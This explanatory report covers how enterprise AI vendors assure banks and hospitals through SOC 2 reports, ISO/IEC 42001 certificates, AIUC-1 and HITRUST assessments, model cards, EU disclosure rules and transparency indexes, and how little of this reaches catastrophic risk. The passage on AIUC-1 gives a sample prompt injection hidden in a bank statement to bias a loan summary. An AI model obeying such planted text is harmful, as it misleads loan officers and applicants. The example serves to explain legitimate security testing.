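# How enterprise AI vendors assure banks and hospitals, and whether that assurance covers catastrophic risk

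## What do banks and hospitals ask of an AI vendor, and why?

Banks, hospitals and other organisations buy artificial intelligence from outside companies for tasks such as reviewing loan applications, answering customers and writing up medical visits. A company that sells an AI product or access to a model is a vendor, and the company that trained the underlying model is the developer. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when it sells access to models it trained. A start-up that sells a note-taking app for doctors is usually only a vendor and rents its model from another company. To sell to a bank or hospital, a vendor has to provide assurance, which is evidence given to an outsider that a product or organisation meets stated requirements. This evidence includes accountants' reports, certificates, technical documents, contract terms and test results. Purchasing departments were asking payroll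 and cloud-storage companies for most of the same kinds of evidence years before generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) came on the market.

Governments and AI researchers also worry about catastrophic risks, such as a terrorist group building a biological weapon with a model's help, or humans losing control of AI systems. Commercial assurance was not designed to address these risks. But it is an established way for outsiders to check on AI companies, and paying customers demand it, so it matters how much it covers them.

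Two invented buyers serve as examples. The first is a US bank with $100 billion in assets, which pays a vendor $2 million a year for a lending assistant. The assistant reads loan applications, summarises them for loan officers and drafts letters to applicants. The second is a US hospital that wants a tool to listen to consultations and draft the clinical note for the doctor to correct and sign.

### How much they already use

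Both purchases are ordinary. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports on a survey of 196 firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates conduct in UK finance. About 86% were using AI, up from 75% in 2024, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), though the two regulators warn that the mix of respondents has changed between surveys. Generative AI made up 56% of the systems reported. Of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, but only 2% let agents act with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected agents to be making payments, executing trades or approving customer outcomes within a year. A lending assistant that leaves the decision to a loan officer fits this pattern.

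American hospitals have adopted generative AI faster than they expected. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to within a year, which would have brought the total to about 56%. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (2026), by the same three researchers, reports that 77% used it in 2025, based on a national survey with 2,203 usable responses. The most common use was software that drafts notes from recorded visits, which 73% of hospitals had and our invented hospital is considering.

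### Why the vendor's word is not enough

Both organisations are regulated buyers, meaning their own regulators hold them responsible for the tools they use. The *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and the two other federal bank regulators, applies the same standard to a bank whether it does a job itself or pays someone else to do it. If the lending assistant's summaries make applicants from one neighbourhood look riskier than they are, the examiners and the applicants' lawyers will go to the bank. The vendor may lose a contract, but it has no banking licence at stake. Similarly, a doctor who signs an AI-drafted note is responsible for its contents, and the hospital keeps its own duties under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, when a vendor handles patients' records.

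The buyer also sees very little of what it is responsible for. Most leading developers keep their code, training data and model weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves) private. Some do publish weights, but a bank cannot tell from billions of numbers how a model will treat an applicant with an irregular income. In *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, Wraight (2026) reports that 24% of respondents to the UK survey reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, against 77% for systems they had built. Some 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts instead. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rate most important to their business, up from 35% two years earlier.

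US regulators expect that a vendor will sometimes refuse to give a bank the information it wants. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, the bank may still buy the product, but it should record what it could not find out and assess the resulting risk. It should then look for other evidence, add its own controls or choose another supplier. Much of the guidance lists things a bank "typically considers" in proportion to the risk, so two banks can assemble quite different files for the same product and both satisfy their examiners. An account worth $2 million a year also gives a bank more bargaining power with a start-up than with Microsoft, and a bank that cannot change a standard contract has to decide whether to accept it.

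### The chain behind the product

When a bank or hospital buys an AI product, several companies have usually helped supply it. The developer trains the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known developers, but some concentrate on business customers. These include IBM, which trains the Granite models, and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells to banks, telecoms firms, manufacturers and governments. Cloud resellers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out access to their own and other developers' models, alongside storage and computing power. Application builders turn a model into a product for a particular job. They include Microsoft, whose Dragon Copilot drafts clinical notes, and Epic, which supplies electronic health records to more than half of the hospitals in the 2025 survey.

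Many firms have more than one role in the supply chain. IBM also hosts other companies' models, and Google trains models, runs a cloud and sells finished applications. A hospital may not think of itself as buying from a model developer. When Epic began adding generative features to its records software in 2023, it used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, so two companies stood between the hospital and OpenAI. Richwine and colleagues found that 85% of the hospitals with generative AI had tools from third parties and 61% had tools from their records supplier, so many had both.

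A vendor can also inherit assurance from a supplier in this chain, and a buyer can easily mistake the supplier's assurance for the vendor's own. In May 2026 Second Front (2026), a software company with a hosting platform for government customers, announced that Cohere had achieved "FedRAMP High", the most demanding level of the US government's security authorisation for cloud services. Cohere did this in under 90 days because it inherited the controls of a platform that already had the authorisation. This is legitimate, and it avoids examining the same data centre twice. But the inherited controls concern the platform's security, so an agency that wants to know how well Cohere's model summarises a benefits claim needs other evidence.

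Where the model runs also determines who can monitor its use. Version 1.0 of Cohere's *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (2025) describes fully private installations in which Cohere has no access to the customer's data or computing environment. Banks like this because it keeps their data private. Cohere watches for abuse and cuts off offending accounts where it can see how customers use its models, but it expects customers with private installations to do the monitoring themselves.

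For this reason, the Federal Reserve guidance has banks ask about a vendor's subcontractors as well as the vendor. They will keep finding the same companies. DIGIT reports that the three largest providers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships in the UK survey. The UK Treasury has designated the local arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, meaning that their failure could disrupt the financial system. Regulators were due to begin overseeing them directly in July 2026. That oversight is about resilience, as Wraight notes, and banks must still do their own due diligence. None of the four companies has training models as its main business.

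### The due-diligence file

Due diligence is the buyer's investigation of a vendor before signing a contract. Large vendors now prepare for it. Anthropic, for example, keeps a public page for customers' security, legal and procurement teams, with links to its audit reports, certificates, commercial terms and data terms. Our bank's file on the lending assistant would contain roughly the following.

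Security reports come first, because the bank wants to know whether the vendor can keep its data safe. The usual one is a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, in which an independent accountant examines the controls that a service company uses to protect its customers' systems and data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory, and the vendor chooses which of the others to include and which parts of its system are examined. In a Type I report, the accountant judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months, and lists any failures found. For example, if departing staff must lose their access within a day,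 a Type I accountant checks that the rule exists and that the vendor has a workable way to enforce it, while a Type II accountant also checks when a sample of people who left during the period lost access. Buyers therefore prefer Type II, but they still have to read the report, because it can list failures or cover a different product from the one on sale.

Cohere writes that it aligns its security programme to SOC 2 Type II. This is the company's own description, so a careful buyer would also ask for the accountant's report. Cohere also has an outside firm carry out a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break in, before significant model releases. The results belong in this part of the file.

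The bank also asks for an AI certificate, usually to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. The bank uses it to check whether the vendor has people, policies and reviews specifically for AI. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, the bank should consider whether the scope and results of both certificates and SOC reports are relevant to the activity it is paying for.

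The bank uses the model documentation to try to establish what the model is for, how the developer tested it and where it is weak. UK firms struggle most with this step. When asked about governance, 54% cited difficulty applying their usual model-risk principles to vendor-supplied models, according to Wraight.

The data terms specify where customers' information goes, who may see it, how long the vendor keeps it and whether anyone may train a model on it. These terms matter even more to the hospital, because its tool records people describing their symptoms. US bank regulators also want the contract to require prompt notice of a breach, and the return or destruction of the data when the relationship ends.

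An indemnity is a promise to defend the customer against certain legal claims and pay the resulting awards, so the bank knows who pays if someone sues. The regulators advise banks to compare any limit on the vendor's liability with the loss the bank might suffer, and to check whether the clause instead makes the bank protect the vendor.

An audit right allows the bank or its regulator to inspect the vendor, or to send someone else to do it. Often the contract instead lists reports that the vendor will supply each year, and the bank keeps its own inspection as a fallback.

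Finally, buyers ask for test results to find out whether the product works on their own cases. A vendor's score on a public benchmark is weak evidence of how the product will perform at a rural hospital with many elderly patients. Most buyers run their own tests. A survey of 27 US health systems, described by Pennic (2026) in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, found that 92% tested AI before deployment, though only 44% had a dedicated testing environment. The sample is very small, but the UK figures show a similar pattern. DIGIT notes that almost every firm in the full survey had an AI policy, while only about half reported continuing monitoring or periodic reviews. Buyers seem better at checking a product before deployment than at monitoring it afterwards, which is a problem because vendors update the software every few months.

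### Customer harm and catastrophic risk

Everything in this file protects the buyer, its customers or its patients. Catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass casualties, very large economic damage or lasting loss of human control, falls mostly on people who are not party to the sale.

Cohere's framework rates the harms an enterprise vendor considers by likelihood and severity. A CV-screening tool that discriminates rates high on both, and insecure code rates medium to high on both. Malware rates high to very high for severity but low for likelihood, because companies usually control what employees do with their systems. These ratings are sensible for one customer's workplace, and Cohere adds that a consumer chatbot would have a different profile. But if a model can give real help to someone making a pathogen, the danger depends on everyone who can reach that model, including other customers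 and anyone who steals the weights. Our bank could document its lending assistant flawlessly while a stranger used the same model, through another company's product, to plan an attack.

Ordinary mistakes are also more frequent than catastrophes. Suppose the bank handles 50,000 applications a year and the assistant makes a serious mistake in one summary out of 200. That gives the bank 250 mistakes a year, enough to look for a pattern and find out whether a fix has worked. Nobody can learn about engineered pandemics this way, so the evidence has to come from experiments and argument before one happens, and a clean record over several years proves little.

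Customer harms are also easier to repair than a catastrophe. A bank can reopen an application and compensate the applicant. If a wrong dose in a clinical note kills a patient, the death can't be undone, but the harm is limited, the hospital survives to investigate it, and the family has someone to sue. A catastrophe could cost more than any vendor owns, and after a lasting loss of control over AI, there might be nobody able to put things right.

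The two kinds of risk overlap in places, mainly in computer security. In the UK survey, 57% of respondents rated the current risk of criminals exploiting AI-related cyber threats at scale as high or severe, and 80% did so for the next one to three years. Access controls that protect a bank's records from thieves may also protect a developer's model weights. There is little overlap beyond security. Developers describe how they handle the worst dangers in separate documents called frontier safety frameworks, and regulators do not prompt banks to read them. The Federal Reserve guidance lists fourteen due diligence topics, including a vendor's finances and insurance, but none covers harm the product might do to people with no connection to the bank.

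## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate show?

The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate comes closest, of the items in the bank's file, to covering harm to strangers, because the standard requires a company to consider how its AI affects society. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which consists of the policies, roles, records and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work.

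An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an outside auditor found an AI management system in place and working. It does not show that a model is accurate, fair or safe, because the standard sets no minimum requirements for how a model behaves. The vendor decides what the system covers and how strict its rules are, so two certificates can give a buyer very different levels of assurance.

### What a company has to do

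The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024) is identical to the international text. Suppose the vendor of our bank's lending assistant wants to comply with it.

The vendor first sets the scope of its management system, which might include the lending assistant but leave out a chatbot sold to shops. The vendor must also work out its role for each AI system. ISO distinguishes, for example, between producers, who design and develop AI, and providers, who supply AI products and services. Senior managers then issue an AI policy and give people in named roles the authority to carry it out.

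The vendor then assesses its risks. It writes down its criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, identifies the risks, estimates how each would affect the company, individuals and society, and compares the results with the criteria. One vendor might accept a serious mistake in one of every 200 loan summaries, while a competitor might accept one in 50. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so both can be certified if they apply their own methods consistently and keep records.

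The impact assessment is separate and covers effects on people outside the company. The vendor has to consider the consequences of the assistant's intended use and "foreseeable misuse". For example, it might find that the assistant's summaries tend to make applicants with irregular incomes look weaker than they are. The vendor must document the result and take it into account in the risk assessment, but it can decide whether to show the result to anyone outside the company.

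The vendor then chooses controls, which are measures to reduce the risks. Annex A of the standard lists 38 of them in nine groups. One requires a company to record where its data came from, another to keep event logs at least while the system is in use, and another to give outsiders a way to report harm. The vendor must compare its own controls with this list, but it can leave some out and add others. It records its choices in a statement of applicability, with a reason for including or omitting each control. For example, a vendor that rents its model and trains nothing might omit some of the controls on acquiring data. Managers must approve the plan and formally accept any remaining risk.

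Even the controls that a vendor adopts leave many decisions to the vendor. For testing, it must "define and document verification and validation measures" and specify criteria for using them, but it chooses the tests and the passing scores. Google Cloud states on its *ISO/IEC 42001* page that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

Finally, the vendor must carry out internal audits at planned intervals, and senior managers must review the results. When the vendor finds that it has broken a requirement, it must correct the problem, look for the cause, consider whether the same thing could happen elsewhere and check whether the fix worked. If a model update makes the lending assistant drop applicants' second incomes, under a good management system somebody is responsible for noticing and has the logs to trace the change.

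### How certification works

A company can follow the standard without a certificate. ISO does not issue certificates, so a company that wants one hires an audit firm, known as a certification body. *ISO 42001 explained*, by the certification body DQS, describes a two-stage audit. In the first stage, auditors read the documents and judge whether the company is ready. In the second, they interview staff and sample records to check whether the company does what the documents describe. At our lending vendor, they might pick a recent model update and ask for the risk assessment that should have come before it.

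A certificate usually runs for three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year and a renewal audit at the end, according to Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* page. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certificate in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. A vendor may change the underlying model several times between audits.

Anyone can issue certificates, so buyers look for accredited certification, which means that a national accreditation body has checked the certification body. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* page explains that Schellman, a US audit firm, certified AWS, and that the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredited Schellman. The board belongs to the International Accreditation Forum, so countries with a member in the forum recognise Schellman's certificates. In Britain, the national accreditation body, UKAS, accredits BSI.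 An accreditation body checks that the auditors are competent and follow proper procedures, but it does not audit AWS again.

For the first year and a half, certification bodies worked under general rules for auditing management systems, with no published international standard specific to AI. In July 2025, ISO (2025) published one, ISO/IEC 42006. It requires audit teams to have technical competence in AI, and an annex sets out how to calculate the length of an audit. A certification body may not advise a client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, nor may it do the client's internal audits, even if it calls them "assessments". It also needs insurance or something equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover. This is not product liability cover, so a loan applicant harmed by the lending assistant could not count on it.

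AWS, Google Cloud, Anthropic, Cohere and Microsoft all announced their first certificates before ISO published these rules. Buyers therefore have a reason to ask about each vendor's most recent audit, though the earlier ones were not necessarily bad.

Under the new rules, the vendor still chooses and pays its auditor, which is a conflict of interest. In *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, Gauthier and Leist praise IBM's auditor, Schellman, for "exceptional client service" and report that IBM finished the process in under three months with zero non-conformities (failures to meet a requirement). A well-prepared company could earn that result honestly. But AWS and Microsoft have also announced clean audits, and no company has much reason to advertise a bad one, so a clean result does little to help a bank tell an excellent vendor from an adequate one.

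### Reading the scope statement

The scope statement lists the products, sites and activities that the certificate covers. It is usually a few lines long and is the most useful part of the certificate for a buyer.

Automation Anywhere, for example, sells software for automating office work. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for the company covers "the Artificial Intelligence Management System" that supports a list of its products. According to the small print, the certificate "shall in no way imply that the organization's products, processes or services" are certified.

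The list covers all the AI-based automation software that the company delivers to customers, including "custom homegrown models" and other developers' models that it accesses through Microsoft, Google and Amazon. But the next line limits this to software "hosted in AAI managed instances" of Amazon's and Google's clouds (AAI is the company). That wording would exclude software that a bank ran on its own servers. The certificate also lists the company's roles as "AI Provider and AI User". ISO classes developers as producers, so a careful buyer would ask which controls applied when the company built its homegrown models. The answer should be in the statement of applicability, which the certificate identifies by version and date.

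ServiceNow sells software for running IT and staff services. In *ServiceNow achieves ISO certification for its AI management system*, Elmer (2025) writes that the company's certificate "validates that ServiceNow AI capabilities meet rigorous standards and requirements", but according to a footnote, its scope "is limited to the Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) supporting ServiceNow AI". A reader who skipped the footnote would think that somebody had tested the AI. The footnote also mentions "internally developed and third-party AI models". For the third-party models, the certificate covers how ServiceNow manages its use of them, and the companies that trained them would need their own certificates.

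AWS's 2024 certificate named four services: Bedrock, which rents out models from several developers; Q Business, a workplace assistant; Textract, which reads documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. Customers could check whether a service they used was on the list. A hospital that used Textract to read referral letters, for example, could see that it was covered. AWS runs Bedrock but did not train many of the models on it, so a certificate for Bedrock covers AWS's management of the service but not, for example, how Anthropic trained Claude.

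A vendor's certificate does not extend to its customers. AWS tells customers that they are not "automatically certified by association", and Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* tells those who want a certificate to have an assessor examine their own organisation and how it uses the product.

### Which vendors hold one

As of late 2026, most of the big enterprise vendors hold a certificate, but what it covers varies. Google Cloud's covers its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app. Salesforce's covers its AI platform, its Agentforce agents and the AI in Slack. Oracle has certificates for five management systems, including one for its cloud AI services and another for Oracle Health, so a hospital should ask for the one that covers the service it uses. Where Oracle's services include other companies' models, it refers customers to the documents those companies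 publish.

Microsoft's list of certified products has grown quickly, and CentrumXP's *Microsoft 365 Copilot przeszedł kluczowy audyt bezpieczeństwa z doskonałym wynikiem*, a Polish news report, counts eight. One is Dragon Copilot, the sort of note-drafting tool our hospital wants. Its certificate would show the hospital that Microsoft has a process for managing the tool's risks, but the hospital would still have to find out how often the tool gets a dose wrong.

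The history of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's office assistant, shows that a product can stay certified when the models behind it change. CentrumXP reports that Copilot ran mainly on one family of models from Azure OpenAI when it was first certified in March 2025. A year later, the same management system covered a product built on several. Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test* reports that auditors found no non-conformities in the second audit and suggested no improvements. The change was permissible because Microsoft only had to manage it by its own rules. But a bank that tested Copilot in 2025 could have been using quite a different product in 2026, certified under the same standard.

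IBM, which trains its own models, has a certificate that covers the management system for its Granite language models. Gauthier and Leist describe this scope carefully in places, but they also quote an IBM vice-president on "ISO 42001 certification for our flagship Granite models". TechRepublic's *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* then reported that the models "are ISO 42001 certified" and attributed the certificate to ISO, thereby presenting a certificate for IBM's procedures as an international body's approval of a model.

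Anthropic (2025) announced an accredited certificate for its AI management system in January 2025. Its help page lists the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products and covers consumer plans elsewhere. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in a public register of such credentials, describes the standard but names no products. Cohere (2025) announced its certificate in June 2025. Cohere's *Trust Center* offers the document to customers but does not state its scope on the page. A bank planning a private installation, where Cohere cannot see how the model is used, should check the document to confirm that it covers that arrangement.

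OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated July 28, lists a SOC 2 report and ISO certificates for security and privacy for its enterprise products, but not ISO/IEC 42001. This absence does not show that OpenAI's models are less safe than those of certified companies, because OpenAI may manage its AI work just as thoroughly without the certificate, which would not have measured the models.

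### Certificates that involve testing the product

ISO has a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17065, for bodies that certify products and services. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a management-system certificate can form part of a product certification scheme, so that auditors need not repeat the same checks. The product must still meet requirements of its own, which private organisations have begun to write.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI products, launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025. An audit firm checks the vendor's policies and safeguards, much as it would for ISO/IEC 42001. Testers also attack the agent, trying to make it leak data, invent answers or misuse its tools. With the lending assistant, they might hide the sentence "describe this applicant as low-risk" in a bank statement and see whether the summary changes.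 The certificate lasts a year, and the vendor must repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep it.

This gives a buyer much more direct evidence about the product than ISO/IEC 42001 does. AIUC-1 also has requirements on preventing cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, none of which Annex A mentions. But AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors and has a commercial interest in the insurance, and no national accreditation body backs the certificate. The tests also cover only one vendor's agent, so another company's product built on the same model may lack the safeguards that passed.

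HITRUST, a US organisation whose security certificates are common in healthcare, added an AI security assessment in late 2024. It has up to 44 requirements on top of HITRUST's general security assessments, and it applies to a particular AI system the vendor has deployed. An outside assessor tests whether the protections work, and HITRUST reviews the evidence before issuing the certificate. The certificate lasts one or two years, depending on which general assessment the vendor took. HITRUST also offers a broader AI risk management assessment with 51 controls, which produces a report but no certificate.

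For our hospital, the security assessment would be good evidence that attackers will find it hard to reach patients' recordings or tamper with the note-drafting tool, but it would not show that the notes are accurate. A secure tool can still write "no chest pain" when the patient reported chest pain, so the hospital has to check for such mistakes using recordings of its own consultations.

### Is the certificate worth asking for?

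The best argument for ISO/IEC 42001 is that many failures in companies have mundane causes. Nobody knew whose job it was to check the new version, or somebody found a fault and had nowhere to report it. BSI lists clear roles and documented decisions among the standard's benefits. BSI sells certification, so it is not neutral, but both benefits follow from the text, which requires companies to assign responsibility and keep records. Annex A also includes a process for reporting concerns, which a company can leave out only if it gives a reason. A later section considers whether certified companies do better in practice.

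The standard also gives buyers and vendors a shared vocabulary. Oracle describes its certificates as a common point of reference for customers in regulated industries. This is convenient for a bank with 60 AI vendors, which can ask each one for an impact assessment or a statement of applicability and expect the vendor to know what that means. The vocabulary is also spreading. India adopted the text unchanged in 2024, and the Slovenian standards body published a European edition in May 2026 (SIST, 2026).

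Critics can fairly object that a company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. The usual defence is that one standard has to serve a hospital, a bank and a model developer, and no single error rate would suit all three. That seems right to a point, but the buyer needs to see the limit the vendor has set, and the standard does not guarantee this. A company must make its chosen controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate". Microsoft puts its Copilot certificate and audit report on a portal for customers. Our bank should ask the lending vendor for the same, along with the statement of applicability and the criteria for acceptable risk. With those documents, it can at least argue about whether one bad summary in 200 is good enough, which it cannot do with the certificate alone.

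The standard can cover catastrophic risk, although its everyday use might suggest otherwise. "Foreseeable misuse" is broad enough to include a terrorist asking a model for help with a pathogen, and the impact assessment has to cover societies as well as individuals. A developer could include its work on such dangers in its management system, and an auditor could then check that it ran the assessments it had promised and that the responsible managers had signed off the remaining risk. But no clause requires a test for dangerous capabilities, and an auditor could not use the standard to overrule a developer that had followed its own process and judged a grave risk acceptable. Most of the published scopes also name products on sale, so they can leave out a developer's most capable model if only its own staff use it.

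## What do vendors disclose about their models and training data?

A certificate describes how a company manages its AI work, so our bank has to read what the developer has written to learn about the model behind the lending assistant. Some developers publish a great deal and others almost nothing. The main laws that require a minimum level of disclosure have applied only since 2025.

### Model cards and system cards

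The most common document is a model card, a short description of what a model is for, what it accepts and produces, how it scored on tests and where it is weak. A system card covers the model together with its safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and usually spends more pages on misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic publish a system card with each major model, and some run to more than a hundred pages. The bank might learn from a model card how well the model reads long documents, and from a system card how often it helps with fraud when asked. Neither would describe the lending assistant, because the vendor has added its own instructions and connected the model to the bank's files.

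Developers have no common format for describing their models, so a buyer comparing two models has to read two quite different documents. In IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI*, Rakesh Jain, who manages the data platform behind IBM's Granite models, points out that software cannot easily read an ordinary model card. IBM has therefore published details of its Granite 4.0 models and their datasets in a structured format. It describes this as a first step towards an AI "bill of materials", modelled on the parts lists that manufacturers keep. A bank with 60 AI vendors could use such files to check automatically whether each model's licence and test results meet its policy. The bank would gain much more if other developers published them too, but standards bodies are still working on a common format.

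Some developers also publish documentation late or not at all. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Google was so slow to release a model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, although it had written one for Llama 2.

### The documents that EU law requires

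The EU AI Act sets minimum disclosures for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and underlie most of the generative products that banks and hospitals buy. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of new models to give documentation to companies that build those models into their own products. Under Annex XII, the documentation must include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, size, architecture and licence, along with instructions for integrating it. The developer must also describe the type and origin of the training data and how it selected the data.

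This helps the bank only indirectly, because the documents go to the company that builds the lending assistant, and the developer does not have to publish them or send them to the bank. An American vendor that sells nothing in Europe probably could not demand the documents, although a developer that has already written them for European customers could easily share them. The bank should ask its vendor which documents it received. Developers that release a model under an open licence, as IBM does with Granite, are exempt from the duty to provide these documents unless the Act classes the model as a systemic risk.

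A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lets developers show that they comply and encourages them to consider making some of the documentation public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven of the 13 developers it studied had signed the whole code. The researchers doubted that the code had made those companies more open yet, because it was published halfway through their study.

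### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

That study is the third and latest edition of an index of how much developers make public. It scores developers on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four concern what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and money. Thirty concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and how the developer releases it. The other 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model, how the developer enforces its rules and how outsiders can report problems.

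In spring 2025, the team contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports on their flagship models, and the team compiled reports on six more from public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each indicator separately. They agreed 89% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. The companies could then send corrections or new information, which raised scores by about ten points on average. The final scores come from the study and the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

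| Developer | Score out of 100 | Main customers | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Businesses | Developer |
| Writer | 72 | Businesses | Developer |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Businesses | Developer |
| Anthropic | 46 | Both | Index team |
| Google | 41 | Both | Developer |
| Amazon | 39 | Businesses | Developer |
| OpenAI | 35 | Both | Developer |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Both | Index team |
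| Meta | 31 | Consumers | Developer |
| Alibaba | 26 | Both | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | Both | Index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | Consumers | Index team |
| xAI | 14 | Both | Index team |

The average was 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of that fall may come from changes to the test, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and the team had made several others stricter. But some developers also disclosed less. OpenAI stopped naming its computing supplier, which it had named in 2024, and AI21 stopped giving the size of its training data. Training data was the weakest area. Eight of the 13 developers scored no points for describing its basic properties, such as its size or the languages in it.

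Firms that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, against 30 for firms that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because a company that builds on a model takes on some of its risks. That is plausible, and IBM advertises its openness, but the business group has only four members, and one of them, Amazon, scored slightly below the overall average. All four also wrote their own reports, which let them disclose things that a search of public documents would have missed. Only two of the seven mixed firms, Google and OpenAI, wrote their own, and self-reporting can't explain the whole gap because those two averaged 38.

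Cohere and Microsoft declined to take part in the index. One company that declined, which the researchers do not name, told them this type of transparency was not appropriate for enterprise-focused companies. So a bank can't assume a vendor will be open with the public just because it sells to businesses. The vendor may give customers more information under a confidentiality agreement, but the index does not measure that.

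### What a high score does not show

The index awards points for disclosure, regardless of how good the disclosed results are. IBM published a Granite model's scores on seven kinds of harm, including 0.87 for deception and 0.81 for leaking personal information (higher is better). It would have earned the same point with scores of 0.4. A bank that handles applicants' tax returns still has to decide whether 0.81 is good enough.

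A developer can also earn points without giving much information. IBM got full marks on three indicators about new human-written data by saying it had acquired none for Granite. It earned another point on payments to data suppliers, partly by explaining that one contract barred it from revealing the terms. These rules are fair, since IBM cannot describe workers it did not hire, but they let a developer score 95 without disclosing 95 useful facts. The index team also does not inspect companies' internal records to check their answers.

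A developer's total score can differ widely from its score on the part a buyer cares about most. IBM, Anthropic and OpenAI each earned 80% of the points for describing the safeguards built into their models, although OpenAI's total is 60 points below IBM's. No developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so a bank cannot tell whether a model worked out the answers to a benchmark or had already seen them.

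The ranking could easily mislead readers about catastrophic risk. IBM estimates that it spent about $10 million on its Granite 3 model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). That is very little by the standards of OpenAI or Google, and a model of that size is much less likely than the largest ones to help someone build a biological weapon. Wan and colleagues found that developers disclose the least about computing power for the models thought to use the most. Of the 13 developers, seven published thresholds for judging when a risk is too high, and eight described how they protect their weights from theft. But only four tested their models for risks before release and published the results when the models came out.

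### What a provenance record contains

Data provenance is the record of where training data came from, what rights the developer has to it and how the developer processed it. The Data & Trust Alliance, a non-profit consortium of large companies, has written standards for these records. The Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists the eight areas the standards cover: the data's source, its lineage (what has happened to it since), legal rights, privacy protection, age, type, intended use and restrictions.

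Suppose the lending vendor trains its assistant further on 10,000 old loan files from another bank. A good record would show which bank supplied the files, when that bank created them, which tool the vendor used to remove names, and that the contract allows training but forbids resale. If our bank later learned that the other bank had discriminated against applicants in 2019, it could ask whether any of the files came from that year.

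IBM tested the standards on its own clearance process, in which staff review each dataset before anyone trains on it. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) reports that reviews became faster, but it gives no figures and says that other changes at the time also helped. It adds that public records of where data came from can be wrong or missing, so staff have to track down the details by hand. IBM also objected to a question about whether a dataset was anonymised, because the answer depends on which legal definition a person uses, and proposed instead asking which privacy tool the supplier had used. In March 2025, the standards organisation OASIS announced a committee to develop the standards further, with support from IBM, Cisco, Intel and Microsoft, according to OASIS Open's *OASIS to Advance Global Adoption of Data & Trust Alliance's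 Data Provenance* (2025).

IBM's account of its Granite data is the fullest that any developer gave the index. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, which reproduces the company's answers, names the five largest public sources, including FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages, and four suppliers of licensed data, including IEEE, an engineers' association. IBM says its own web crawler obeys robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website crawlers should not visit. Before training, IBM removes code that lacks a permissive licence, pages from sites known for pirated or harmful content, malware, abusive language and duplicates.

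About 40% of the documents IBM collected concern finance and business, and 6% concern health. IBM calculated these shares before deciding how much of each source to use, so the mix in the model's training data may be different.

Even IBM's record has gaps. Its entry for FineWeb does not list who wrote the pages in that dataset. Some datasets that IBM put together are not public, so outsiders could not rebuild the whole collection. The index still gave IBM the point for replicability because the rule applies only to data that outsiders can obtain, not to data a developer made itself. IBM also generated some training examples with Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral. In 2025, Mistral earned no points for disclosing what went into its flagship model, so a buyer who traces IBM's data back to Mixtral is unlikely to learn much more.

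IBM gave direct access to its training data to Schellman, the outside firm that audited it for its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Stanford HAI notes that no other developer in the index gave outside auditors such access.

### What the EU and California make public

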